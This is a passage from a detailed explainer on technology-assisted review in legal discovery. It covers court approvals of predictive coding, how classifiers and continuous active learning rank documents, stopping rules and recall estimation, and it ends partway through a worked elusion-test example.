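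The English High Court also approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho v. MWB Property* (2016), in which former company directors faced claims worth tens of millions of pounds. Removing duplicates had cut 17.6 million documents to 3.1 million, and both sides wanted to use predictive coding to review them. The judge listed ten factors in favour and none against. Among them were that the software would apply a senior lawyer's judgment consistently, whereas many junior reviewers would each use their own, and that the parties had time to try another method if it failed.

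The parties in *Brown v. BCA Trading* (2016) disagreed about which search method to use. The company that held most of the documents estimated that predictive coding would cost £132,000, compared with £250,000 to £338,000 for a keyword search. The petitioner preferred keywords, but the court had heard no argument that predictive coding would work less well, and it ordered the cheaper method. This was consistent with the American approach, because the company was asking to use the software on its own documents.

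In *McConnell Dowell v. Santam* (2016), the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, also quoted the Irish judgment.

England has since gone further than *Hyles*. Practice Direction 57AD, the disclosure rule for its Business and Property Courts since 2022, requires parties to consider technology-assisted review. They may still decide against it, but they must explain why, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents to review.

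### Was the evidence strong enough?

Dana Remus, a law professor, argued in *The Uncertain Promise of Predictive Coding* (2014) that lawyers and judges had embraced the method too quickly and on too little evidence. She also worried about how much of a lawyer's work was passing to vendors. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs had also questioned the evidence, claiming that predictive coding's accuracy in TREC's tests ranged from 10% to 67%.

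The way courts cited the research supports Remus's criticism. Burns and Morton counted at least eight reported decisions that cited the 2011 article. *Selected Court Citations*, a collection of passages compiled by Grossman and Cormack, shows how its findings spread. The Irish court cited a study by Grossman and Cormack and then "a further study" from TREC in 2009, giving average recall and precision for the second. But those averages come from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, so the court presented their work as two separate studies. The English court copied the passage into its own judgment. The apparent agreement among several courts and studies rests largely on five document requests and two teams.

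The experts were also a small group. In a later ruling in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.*, Peck explained why he had appointed Maura Grossman, over Rio Tinto's objection, to help the court with technology-assisted review. She was well qualified, but she had co-written the study that courts cited most often in the method's favour.

Some judges read the research carefully. Judge Cote, for example, wrote that predictive coding had a better record than manual review, but that both "fell well short" of finding everything. She cited each method's range of recall from the 2011 article instead of its average. The two ranges overlap, which can't be seen from the averages alone.

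Supporters of the software replied that manual review had become the standard without passing any test. Researchers had tested it by then, with poor results, but courts had never required a party to prove that its human reviewers were accurate. Shira Scheindlin, another federal judge in Manhattan, came close to doing so in a 2012 freedom-of-information case. She wrote that the FBI would have been wise to check its manual review with more advanced search techniques, because reading every document is tedious and deciding which ones are responsive is subjective.

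This reply justifies ending the presumption that people do better, but it doesn't show that any particular vendor's program works, and the other teams' results at TREC in 2009 give good reason to check. Peck's rule of equal treatment leaves open whether courts should test both methods or neither. Scheindlin's remark suggests testing both, as the court in the *Broiler Chicken* price-fixing litigation provided for in 2018.

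## From 2012: how the software ranks documents and what people still read

Judges who approved technology-assisted review seldom said which kind of software they meant. With many of the programs on sale in 2012, users trained a model on a limited set of labelled documents, then stopped the training and applied the model to the whole collection. With continuous active learning (CAL), training continues until the review ends. In tests since 2014, CAL has usually needed less human reading than the earlier method to reach the same recall, although CAL's developers ran most of those tests.

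The two approaches differ in which documents people label and when, but both use the same fairly simple arithmetic to turn the labels into a ranking.

### Turning words into a score

The software first lists the words in the collection. It usually leaves out very common ones such as "the", and it cuts words such as "connected" and "connection" down to "connect". It then represents each document as a row of numbers, one for each word on the list. Most of the numbers are 0, because a typical document doesn't contain most of the words on the list.

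The numbers are a version of the word weights that Salton proposed. A common formula is

value = (1 + log(occurrences in the document)) × log(documents in the collection ÷ documents containing the word).

With logarithms to base 10, a word that occurs 100 times in a document counts three times as much as a word that occurs once, instead of 100 times as much. Programs usually also rescale each row so that long documents don't score higher just for being long. The example below leaves out this rescaling.

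Suppose a party has 1,000 emails and must find those about prepay transactions. "Prepay" appears in 10 emails, "swap" and "lunch" in 100 each, and "meeting" in 500. In an email that contains each word once, their values are 2, 1, 1 and 0.3. A reviewer has labelled four emails:

| Email | prepay | swap | lunch | meeting | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Responsive |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Responsive |
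| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Not responsive |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not responsive |

Email D is from someone who wants to swap lunch breaks, so "swap" alone can't settle the matter.

A linear classifier gives every word a coefficient, multiplies it by the word's value in the document and adds up the results. The total is the document's score. Logistic regression, a widely used classifier, converts the score into an estimated probability that the document is responsive:

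probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

All the coefficients start at 0, so every email has a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. That is 0.5 too low for A and B, and 0.5 too high for C and D. The program corrects each coefficient by multiplying these errors by the word's values and adding them up:

- prepay: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0
- swap: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- lunch: −0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = −1.0
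- meeting: 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0

Email A now scores 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 92%. B scores 0.5 (62%), D scores −0.5 (38%) and C scores −1.0 (27%). A real program would repeat the correction many times, but these coefficients are good enough to rank unread emails. Email E, which contains "prepay" and "lunch", scores 2 − 1 = 1.0. Email F, which contains only "swap", scores 0.5. The query "prepay AND swap" would have missed both emails.

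The classifier can also pick up words that nobody thought to search for. Suppose E names a bank that appears in ten emails, so the name has a value of 2. The program gave E a probability of 73%. If the reviewer marks E responsive, that probability was 0.27 too low, and the bank's name gets a coefficient of 0.27 × 2 = 0.54. Another email that names the bank but contains none of the four original words now scores 0.54 × 2, or about 1.1, and moves ahead of F. Researchers in the STAIRS study had to trace alternative names like this by hand.

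Other programs use a support vector machine (SVM), which is also a linear classifier. It sets the coefficients to leave the widest gap between the responsive and non-responsive examples. With either method, a classifier that uses only single words ignores their order, so "Smith paid Jones" and "Jones paid Smith" get the same score.

### Random, uncertain or top-ranked documents

In the early method, people label a training set, often a random sample, and the program learns from it. The operator then freezes the model and uses it to score the whole collection, and reviewers read the documents it selects. Some programs choose their own training documents by uncertainty sampling, which picks the documents closest to the dividing line for people to label, such as an email that scores near 0 when the dividing line is 0.

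With random training and uncertainty sampling, the operator must decide when the model is good enough to stop training. The 5% rule in *Da Silva Moore* was one attempt to settle that question. CAL avoids the decision because it has no separate training phase. Reviewers always read the highest-ranked unread documents, and the program learns from every label they give. Grossman and Cormack note that vendors promote CAL as "TAR 2.0" and call the older methods "TAR 1.0".

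Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) compared the three ways of selecting documents. They simulated reviews for four of the TREC 2009 requests and for four legal matters they had worked on, called A to D. The collections held about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents. Whenever a method needed a label, the simulation supplied one based on an earlier review. CAL and uncertainty sampling each started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search, and all three methods added 1,000 documents at a time.

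The table shows how many thousands of documents, including the training documents, people would have had to read to reach 75% recall. The figures for uncertainty sampling and random training apply only if the operator froze the model at the best possible moment.

| Task | Richness | CAL | Uncertainty sampling | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| FAS 140 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
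| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Matter A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Matter B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Matter C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Matter D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |
| Average | | 9.4 | 10.4 | 45.6 |

On average, random training required almost five times as much reading as CAL. For the forecasts request, it required reading 99,000 documents, compared with 6,000 for CAL. At 50 documents an hour, that is 1,980 hours instead of 120.

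Uncertainty sampling nearly matched CAL, but only because the table shows its results at the best stopping point. On the prepay request, freezing the model after 5,000 training documents meant reading about 7,000 documents in all, compared with 237,000 if it was frozen after 2,000. In a real review, the operator could not be sure in advance which stopping point was better.

Random training does badly mainly because responsive documents are rare. At a richness of 0.25%, a random sample of 1,000 documents contains two or three responsive ones, which gives a program very little to learn from. CAL can have the same problem. When Cormack and Grossman started it with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results, it did about as well on most tasks, but on the forecasts request the sample had only two responsive documents. The reviewers would then have had to read 637,000 documents to reach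 75% recall.

CAL can start from a poor keyword search. For the prepay request, the query was "pre-pay" OR "swap", which had 43.6% recall and 3.8% precision. A party that used this query to cull the collection would have excluded more than half of the responsive documents. When CAL started from the same query, it reached 75% recall after 6,000 documents.

Supporters of random training argue that hand-picked examples may bias the program against whole classes of documents. Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples are also biased, towards common types of document. They imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about 1,000 emails, ten of them relevant, but only about 100 spreadsheets. The chance that none of those spreadsheets is relevant is 0.99^100, or 37%, and the program might then learn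 to reject spreadsheets in general.

Some features of the test may have helped CAL. In the four legal matters, documents that the original reviewers never saw counted as non-responsive, so no method got credit for finding them. Cormack and Grossman wrote their own versions of the competing methods and didn't test commercial products. They also have a financial interest, since they filed a patent on active learning in 2013, which is cited in a later patent, *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*. These points are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference from random training, but they matter more for the small difference between CAL and well-timed uncertainty sampling.

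*Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) suggests that active learning may be best for starting a model and may not be worth continuing throughout the review.

### A version with no settings to adjust

Lawyers often said that technology-assisted review needed a skilled operator to choose the training documents and adjust the program. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tried to remove those choices. Their automatic version of CAL works like this:

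1. The user supplies one responsive document, or a short description of the subject that serves as an artificial one.
2. The program picks 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as non-responsive.
3. It trains an SVM on these documents, the starting document and everything people have labelled so far.
4. It drops the 100 random documents from the training set and ranks the unread documents.
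5. A person reads and labels the top-ranked batch. The first batch is a single document.
6. The program adds the new labels to the training set and increases the batch size by a tenth, rounded up.
7. The process repeats from step 2 until the person has found enough responsive documents.

The program includes random documents because a classifier needs examples of both responsive and non-responsive documents. At a richness of 1%, about one of the 100 will actually be responsive, so the program learns from a false label. But it draws a new 100 each round, so a mistake is unlikely to persist. Cormack and Grossman also tried 1,000 random documents, and the results seemed to get worse.

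Small batches let the program learn quickly at the start, when each label adds the most information. Retraining after every document would take too long on a large collection. With batches that grow by a tenth each round, the first ten rounds cover 55 documents, but the running total passes 10,000 in the 54th round.

On the four TREC requests, the automatic version started from the wording of each request and reached 75% recall after 2,200 to 8,300 documents, about 9% to 35% fewer than an updated version of ordinary CAL needed. Cormack and Grossman had developed the method on those same requests, so they also tested it on the four legal matters, 103 subjects in a collection of news stories and 100 older TREC topics. It did as well as or better than the alternatives in the great majority of cases.

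The choice of starting document made little difference. Cormack and Grossman tried starting with a random responsive document, the best match from a keyword search, and the text of the request. Results varied more by chance between runs than between these three options. This supports Judge Peck's view in 2015 that disputes over seed sets had become less important.

On a few topics, the method found almost nothing beyond the starting document. Cormack and Grossman argue that a user would notice this quickly and begin again with a different document. A gap is harder to notice when the program has found plenty of responsive emails but missed a whole subject or file type. In another 2015 study, Cormack and Grossman looked for such gaps by dividing the relevant documents by file type and by subtopic. They report that once CAL had found nearly all the relevant documents overall, it had also found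 nearly all of those in each group. Catalyst, an e-discovery company, later published a similar result.

### Skilled searchers against the automatic baseline

Waterloo and H5 had relied heavily on skilled people in the 2009 tests. TREC's Total Recall Track, which ran in 2015 and 2016, tested how much such people could add to an automatic program. The organisers gave every team a version of the automatic CAL method as a baseline. Teams could run their own fully automatic program, or have people help by running searches, reading documents and choosing training documents by hand.

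Teams sent documents to a server, which immediately returned a label from an existing set, so the organisers could see how many relevant documents each team had found at every point. There were 53 topics in 2015 and 44 in 2016, and the collections included governors' emails, posts from hacker forums, local news, tweets and records from an intensive care unit.

Some teams beat the baseline on particular topics, but according to Grossman and Cormack, none had consistently higher recall for the same number of documents, with or without human help.

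*Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) compares the scores from 2016 using R-precision. This is recall at the point where a team has submitted as many documents as there are relevant ones. If a topic has 1,000 relevant documents and 710 of the first 1,000 submitted are relevant, R-precision is 0.71. The baseline scored 0.71, and the two human-assisted entries scored 0.67 and 0.51.

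Grossman and colleagues then looked for other explanations, including chance, teams that didn't follow the rules, bias in the choice of documents for judging, and disagreement over relevance. They found no evidence that any of these could have changed the ranking. But only two entries were human-assisted, and the baseline's developers helped run the track.

The server also gave every team the same label for a given document, so the tests measured only how well each method chose documents to read. A party probably doesn't need an expert operator to choose the documents, but it still needs people to label them, and their labels won't be as consistent as the server's.

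### Labelling only part of each batch

With CAL, people read every responsive document the review finds, so the work grows with the number of responsive documents. In a collection of a million documents with a richness of 10%, they would need to read at least 75,000 to reach 75% recall. Cormack and Grossman introduced S-CAL, a version of CAL designed to limit this work, in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (2016).

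S-CAL also ranks documents and takes them in growing batches, but once the batches are large, people label only a random part of each one. Suppose they label 20 documents per batch. In a batch of 200, they mark 14 of the 20 as responsive. Each labelled document stands for ten, so the batch holds an estimated 140 responsive documents. The next two batches look like this:

| Batch size | Labelled | Marked responsive | Estimated responsive in batch | Running total |
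|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 14 | 140 | 140 |
| 220 | 20 | 5 | 55 | 195 |
| 242 | 20 | 1 | 12 | 207 |

If later batches contain no more responsive documents, the first 200 documents contain about 68% of the responsive ones (140 of 207), and the first 420 contain about 94%. S-CAL thus estimates a gain curve from 60 labels, and the party can use it to decide where to cut off the ranked list. The estimates are rough where responsive documents are rare. For example, one more "responsive" label in the last batch would add 12 documents to the estimated total.

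Cormack and Grossman found that a fixed amount of training could give effective results on collections from thousands to millions of documents. Cormack and Grossman (2026) report in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that S-CAL trains and runs in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. Converting the documents to numbers beforehand takes less than an hour.

The saving depends on nobody reading most of the documents that S-CAL selects. If the party wants someone to check each one before handing it over, the amount of reading again grows with the number of responsive documents.

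### Have neural models done better?

Neural language models learn how words relate from books and websites, which ought to help in a document review. Such a model already connects "automobile" and "car" before it is trained on any labeled documents, while a linear classifier treats the two words as unrelated until it learns otherwise from the labels.

Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *Goldilocks*, tested this with BERT, a neural model that learned from books and Wikipedia. They simulated reviews of news stories and of emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, and measured the cost of reaching 80% recall. A cost of 1.00 means that BERT cost the same as logistic regression. These are BERT's results after the amount of extra training on each collection that worked best for the news stories:

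| Collection | Selection method | All documents cost the same to read | Training documents cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | Uncertainty sampling | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| News stories | Top-ranked | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Bush emails | Uncertainty sampling | 2.67 | 1.32 |
| Bush emails | Top-ranked | 3.26 | 1.58 |

BERT clearly saved on review of the news stories only with uncertainty sampling, and only the 0.84 was statistically significant. When the program picked the top-ranked documents, as CAL does, BERT was no real improvement. Review of the Bush emails cost more with BERT, though the differences shown weren't statistically significant either. Emails from the public about local people and places have little in common with books and encyclopedias, and most documents in a lawsuit are probably closer to the emails.

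BERT also took about 18 hours of computing per topic, compared with less than half a minute for logistic regression. A table in *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool* (2024) lists a later study that repeated the test on medical literature and cut the time to 42 minutes or less per topic.

Yang and colleagues suggest why BERT's pretraining helps less in document review than in most tasks. The program only has to rank the collection it is learning from, and people keep labelling documents from that collection, so a simple classifier can learn the vocabulary that matters as the review goes on.

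Newer neural models rank documents much better than word-matching formulas when they have only a query to work from. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 combinations of ranking method and search strategy on a web search benchmark. The best combination, a neural ranker called SPLADE with queries rewritten by a language model, found substantially more of the relevant documents than any strategy that relied only on BM25, a standard word-weighting formula. Huo and colleagues describe CAL as another strategy that fits their framework but didn't run it, so their results don't show whether SPLADE would beat a classifier that learns from hundreds of labels.

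In October 2026, Cormack and Grossman reported that CAL and S-CAL did about as well as, or better than, a generative AI tool on documents from one litigation. None of these studies shows that neural models rank legal documents better than linear classifiers, though they may yet do so.

### Who makes the final decision

After the software selects documents, a party can have people check each one or hand over the selection as it is. Cormack and Grossman call these filtered and unfiltered TAR. In filtered TAR, the other side receives only the selected documents that a reviewer also judges responsive. The two methods can give very different results with the same software.

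Suppose a collection has 1,000 responsive documents, and the software selects 2,000 documents that include 900 of them. In unfiltered TAR, the party produces all 2,000, so recall is 90% and precision is 45%. Now suppose reviewers read all 2,000 first, recognise 80% of the responsive documents and wrongly accept 5% of the others. They approve 720 responsive documents and 55 others, so recall falls to 72% and precision rises to 93%. The party pays for 2,000 documents to be read and hands over 180 fewer responsive documents, but it withholds 1,045 documents that its opponent had no right to see.

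Recall measured on the software's selection therefore overstates the recall of a review in which people then filter that selection. After the court allowed predictive coding in *Global Aerospace*, the defendants reported 81% recall. Grossman and Cormack point out that this figure covered only the software's selection, and that the reviewers probably recognised about 70% of the responsive documents they read. Recall for the whole process would then be 0.81 × 0.70, or about 57%.

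Reviewers may not need to read whole documents. In *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018) simulated reviews in which people judged single sentences instead. These reviews were about as accurate as reviews of whole documents, and would take less effort if a sentence is quicker to judge than a document. Real reviewers might find some sentences hard to judge without the surrounding text, which a simulation can't fully test.

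### Whose labels train the program best

Some lawyers argued that only a senior partner, or even a committee from both sides, should label the training documents. This is practical when the training set is small and fixed, but much less so with CAL, where every label trains the program and a review may need tens of thousands of labels.

The 2014 comparison by Cormack and Grossman suggests that ordinary reviewers are good enough to train the software. In matter A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked responsive were in the final production, which followed a second review and quality checks. Continuous active learning (CAL) learned from these labels and still reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents were reviewed, in a collection of more than a million. In matter C, the figure was 43%, and CAL reached the same recall after 4,000 documents.

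The classifier's arithmetic helps explain this. If a reviewer sees 100 responsive emails that contain "prepay" and rejects ten by accident, the other 90 still give the word a positive coefficient. A consistent misunderstanding does more damage because the program learns it too.

Cormack and Grossman simulated reviewers who marked too many documents as relevant, but none who missed most of the relevant documents they read. All the simulated reviewers had recall of at least 84%, far above the estimates for TREC's professional reviewers on two of the 2009 requests. The simulated judgment of each document also stayed the same, whereas real reviewers sometimes change their minds.

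A program can even agree with an expert more than the reviewers who trained it do. Cormack and Grossman's 2017 simulations suggested this, and in their 2026 study S-CAL learned from 2,000 labels by first-pass reviewers. Its overlap with a subject-matter expert was 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the first-pass reviewers. The expert had marked only 73 documents responsive in the sample used for the comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

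These studies show that first-pass labels can train a useful program. None of them compared the results with those of the same program trained on expert labels, so they leave open whether expert labels would be better. Random mistakes do less harm than shared misunderstandings, so an expert's time is probably better spent briefing the reviewers and checking some of their early labels than labelling everything.

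### Reading for privilege

Lawyers have been slower to trust software with privileged documents. *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), by a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, says that technology-assisted review hasn't worked as well for privilege as for responsiveness. Many lawyers therefore still have people check each document for privilege.

Privilege often depends on who wrote and received a message, which may not be clear from the words alone. An email with a lawyer's advice may be privileged when it goes to the client, but not if someone also copies in an outsider. The program would need information about which side each person was on.

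A mistake can also do far more harm. Suppose a party is about to hand over 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are privileged. Finding 95% of the responsive documents would be excellent, but a privilege check with 95% recall would give 100 confidential legal communications to the opponent. A court may order the opponent to return them, but the opponent's lawyers may already have read them. Parties therefore want very high recall in a privilege check and will accept low precision, because a person can read the documents flagged by mistake.

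The Arnold & Porter lawyer used a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR for Privilege, in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. A lawyer first spent nearly two weeks working out whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the documents was aligned with the client or against it. The tool then used this information to sort the documents into categories. Some categories were meant for uncertain cases, such as messages to or from a lawyer that contained no apparent legal advice.

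The lawyer puts the saving at about 75% of the estimated cost of having contract lawyers read everything. This is one firm's estimate for one case, and the article gives no recall figure. According to the article, the tool may not pay off for very large collections, because Relativity charges per document, or for very small ones, because of the preparation required. People still had to read many of the uncertain documents and check samples of those the tool had marked privileged or not privileged.

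## 2016 to 2025: deciding when to stop and estimating what was missed

Continuous active learning (CAL) software keeps serving documents for as long as people read them. The party conducting the review has to decide when the rest aren't worth reading, without knowing how many responsive documents remain. It then has to estimate what it missed, so that it can defend the review to its opponent and the court.

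Researchers have found stopping rules with a statistical guarantee, but most parties use rules without one. Estimating what a review missed has caused more trouble. Many parties check only a sample of the documents that nobody read, which can make a review that found 37% of the responsive documents appear to have found 76%. Between 2018 and 2025, three American courts ordered parties to also check the documents their reviewers had read.

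### Stopping when the review slows down

Early in a CAL review, a large share of the documents reviewers read are responsive, and the share falls as the program runs out of good candidates. The gain curve, which plots responsive documents found against documents read, therefore climbs steeply and then levels off.

The simplest stopping rules end a review when the yield is low. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) had reviewers in an Irish lawsuit stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were responsive in three consecutive batches of 200. At a 5% yield, reviewers read an average of 20 documents to find one responsive document, which costs $16 at 80 cents a document. A party can defend this rule as a sensible limit on cost, but the yield of the last few batches doesn't measure recall. If a review has found 2,000 responsive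 documents, and 2% of the 100,000 unread ones are also responsive, its recall is only 50%.

Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, introduced a stopping rule based on the shape of the whole curve of responsive documents found against documents reviewed. A program finds the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply, and compares the slopes on either side. Suppose reviewers found 900 responsive documents in the first 2,000 and only 10 in the next 1,000. The slope is 0.45 before the knee and 0.01 after it, a ratio of 45. The review stops once the ratio passes a chosen level.

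O'Halloran and colleagues, who include Cormack and Grossman, describe the knee method as reliable at any level of richness. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, class such rules as heuristics. The rules rely on patterns from past reviews and give no statistical guarantee for a new one. For example, a curve can level off because the program has found all the documents on one subject but none yet on another.

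In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) proposed a rule that uses a statistical model to estimate the total number of responsive documents. A version that allows for uncertainty in the estimate had the smallest average squared error in recall among the rules they tested, but it is still a heuristic.

A party can also fix a budget in advance, as MSL tried to do in *Da Silva Moore*. A fixed budget guarantees the cost but not that the review will find any particular share of the relevant documents.

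The "countdown" method starts with an estimate of how many responsive documents the collection contains. Suppose a random sample of 2,400 documents from a collection of a million contains 24 responsive ones, or 1%. The collection then holds an estimated 10,000, and a party aiming for 80% recall stops after finding 8,000. But a sample with 24 responsive documents is consistent with a true total of anywhere from about 6,400 to 14,800. If the total is 14,800, the party stops at 54% recall. If it is 6,400, the party reads the entire collection without reaching 8,000. Lewis and colleagues call the method "seriously flawed" because it ignores this sampling error.

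### Ten responsive documents as a target

Cormack and Grossman's 2016 paper also introduced a stopping rule with a guarantee. Before the review, someone reads random documents until they have found ten responsive ones, called the target set. The review then runs independently of this set and stops only when it has found all ten.

Suppose the review has reached only 70% of the responsive documents. Each target document has a 70% chance of being among them, so the chance that all ten are is

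0.7¹⁰ = 0.028.

The rule will therefore stop a review before 70% recall less than 3% of the time. Cormack and Grossman claimed 95% confidence, which Lewis and colleagues show was cautious. At that confidence level, nine documents are enough for 70% recall and ten for 74%.

The drawback is the amount of reading. At a richness of 1%, someone has to read about 1,000 random documents to find ten responsive ones, and at 0.25% about 4,000. The review must also continue until it reaches the last of the ten, which may rank very low. If the person who chose the ten marked one as responsive by mistake, the program may not serve that document until it has served nearly everything else.

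### Why a party can't keep testing until it passes

A less demanding rule would use the same kind of sample but stop once the review had found the desired percentage of the sample's responsive documents. With ten known responsive documents and a goal of 50% recall, the review would stop after finding five of them. Lewis and colleagues show that, on average, recall under this rule falls short of the goal.

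If every document in a collection is responsive, recall is the share of the collection that people have read. Ten random documents divide the collection into 11 stretches of equal average length, so the fifth document lies, on average, 5/11 of the way through. A review that stops there has an average recall of 45.5% instead of 50%.

The shortfall occurs because the party checks its estimate repeatedly and stops the first time the figure is high enough. Each estimate may be too high or too low. When it is too low, the party simply keeps reviewing, so the review tends to end on an estimate that is too high. *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues, 2013) had described this problem for programs that people test repeatedly while training them. A companion paper, *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified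 Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues), warned that the bias may be unacceptable when someone has to certify a program's performance to a court.

Many practitioners do something similar with the null set, the documents the review left out. When the review slows down, they read a random sample of the unread documents. They stop if the sample contains no responsive documents. Otherwise, they add the sample to the training documents, continue the review and test again later.

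A single test of this kind is sound. Ahmadia and colleagues give a rule of thumb called the Rule of Three: if a random sample of *n* documents contains no responsive ones, one can be 95% confident that the true share is at most about 3/*n*. With 300 documents, that is 1%. If exactly 1% of the unread documents were responsive, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049.

With ten separate tests, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice the review continues between tests and the share of responsive documents falls, so the real risk is lower. But a party that reports only the test it passed, with "95% confidence", overstates how confident it can be.

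### The quantile rule

David Lewis and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this bias and works with any recall goal and sample size. Lewis worked for Reveal-Brainspace, an e-discovery software company.

A review reaches 80% recall when it has found the first four-fifths of the responsive documents, in the order it will find them. In statistics, that position in the order is called a quantile. In a random sample of 50 responsive documents, about 40 should be among that first four-fifths, but chance might put 43 or 44 there. The probability that 45 or more are there is less than 5%. A review that stops when it finds the 45th document in the sample therefore has at least a 95% chance of having reached 80% recall.

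For a sample of *r* responsive documents, the party stops at the smallest number *j* for which

P(at least *j* of the *r* documents lie in the first 80%) ≤ 0.05.

Each document has an 80% chance of being in the first 80%, so the probability comes from the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of getting a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 14 documents, the chance that all of them are in the first 80% is 0.8¹⁴, or 0.044, so the party can stop when it has found all 14. With 13, the chance is 0.055, which is above the 0.05 limit, so no stopping point gives 95% confidence.

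Larger samples let reviewers stop earlier. The last column shows how many random documents a reviewer would have to read, on average, to find the sample at a richness of 1%.

| Responsive documents in the sample | Stop after finding | Share of the sample | Random documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
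| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

The party calculates the stopping number once, before the review begins, so it doesn't make repeated estimates, one of which could end the review by chance. Cormack and Grossman's target set is a special case in which the party must find every document in the sample.

Lewis and colleagues argue that a party should usually pay for more than the smallest sample. The last responsive documents are the most expensive to find, so a stopping rule that aims to find 80% of them but finds 98% can waste a lot of money. They also note that a party may not want to give its opponent more than the law requires.

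They tested the rule on about 160,000 news stories, with nine subjects and 100 random samples of each size. On one subject, the longest review with a sample of 14 responsive documents required reading 14 times as many documents as the longest review with a sample of 30. On another, the longest review with a sample of 14 covered almost the entire collection, and a sample of 129 kept the longest review shortest. But for stories about Algeria, the smallest sample required the least reading. Only 0.24% of the stories were on that subject, so finding each responsive document for the sample required reading about 410 others, and the program found every Algerian story within 6,400 documents anyway.

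Before this, only the target rule gave a valid guarantee for CAL reviews, which Lewis and colleagues say limited the use of CAL. The US Justice Department antitrust division's model agreement, for instance, covered only reviews in which training finishes before the main review begins.

The guarantee does not account for reviewers' mistakes, a limit that matters a great deal in court. Lewis and colleagues count a document as found once a person has read it, even if that person wrongly marks it non-responsive. The 81% that the defendants reported in *Global Aerospace* also leaves out these mistakes, and measuring them takes another test.

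### What a sample of 2,400 documents can show

Parties often validate a finished review with a sample of about 2,400 documents, like the 2,399 in *Da Silva Moore*. Statistical calculators give roughly this number for a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) explains why this is misleading.

The margin is two percentage points of the whole collection. Suppose a party samples 2,400 documents from a collection of a million and finds that 48, or 2%, are responsive. The collection then holds an estimated 20,000 responsive documents, and a margin of two points means 20,000 more or fewer. A more precise calculation, possible only after the party has read the sample, gives a range of 1.48% to 2.65%, or 14,800 to 26,500 documents. For an estimate within 2% of the true number of responsive documents,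 the party would have to read several hundred thousand documents.

Lawyers misunderstand another popular sample size, 385, in a similar way. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, estimating recall to within five points takes about 385 *responsive* documents. At a richness of 2%, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to contain that many.

They illustrate the use of a smaller sample with a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive, from which the review has selected 8,500. The party samples 1,500 of the 491,500 documents it left out and finds 10 responsive ones, an elusion of 0.67%. That implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%. But because the sample contains so few responsive documents, the 95% interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%. This interval is still somewhat too narrow, because it treats the estimated total of 10,000 as exact.

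A party with such a wide interval can't honestly claim that its review found two-thirds of the responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that it should either pay for a larger sample or report the interval and explain that low richness caused it.

### One review, two estimates of recall

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example of how much else can go wrong. Douglas Forrest, who wrote it, has criticised elusion tests in court cases since *Da Silva Moore*.

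A collection holds five million documents. In a CAL review, people read a million of them, marking 250,000 responsive and 750,000 non-responsive. Nobody reads the other four million. Afterwards, an expert reads random samples from all three groups:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 225,000 |
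| Marked non-responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

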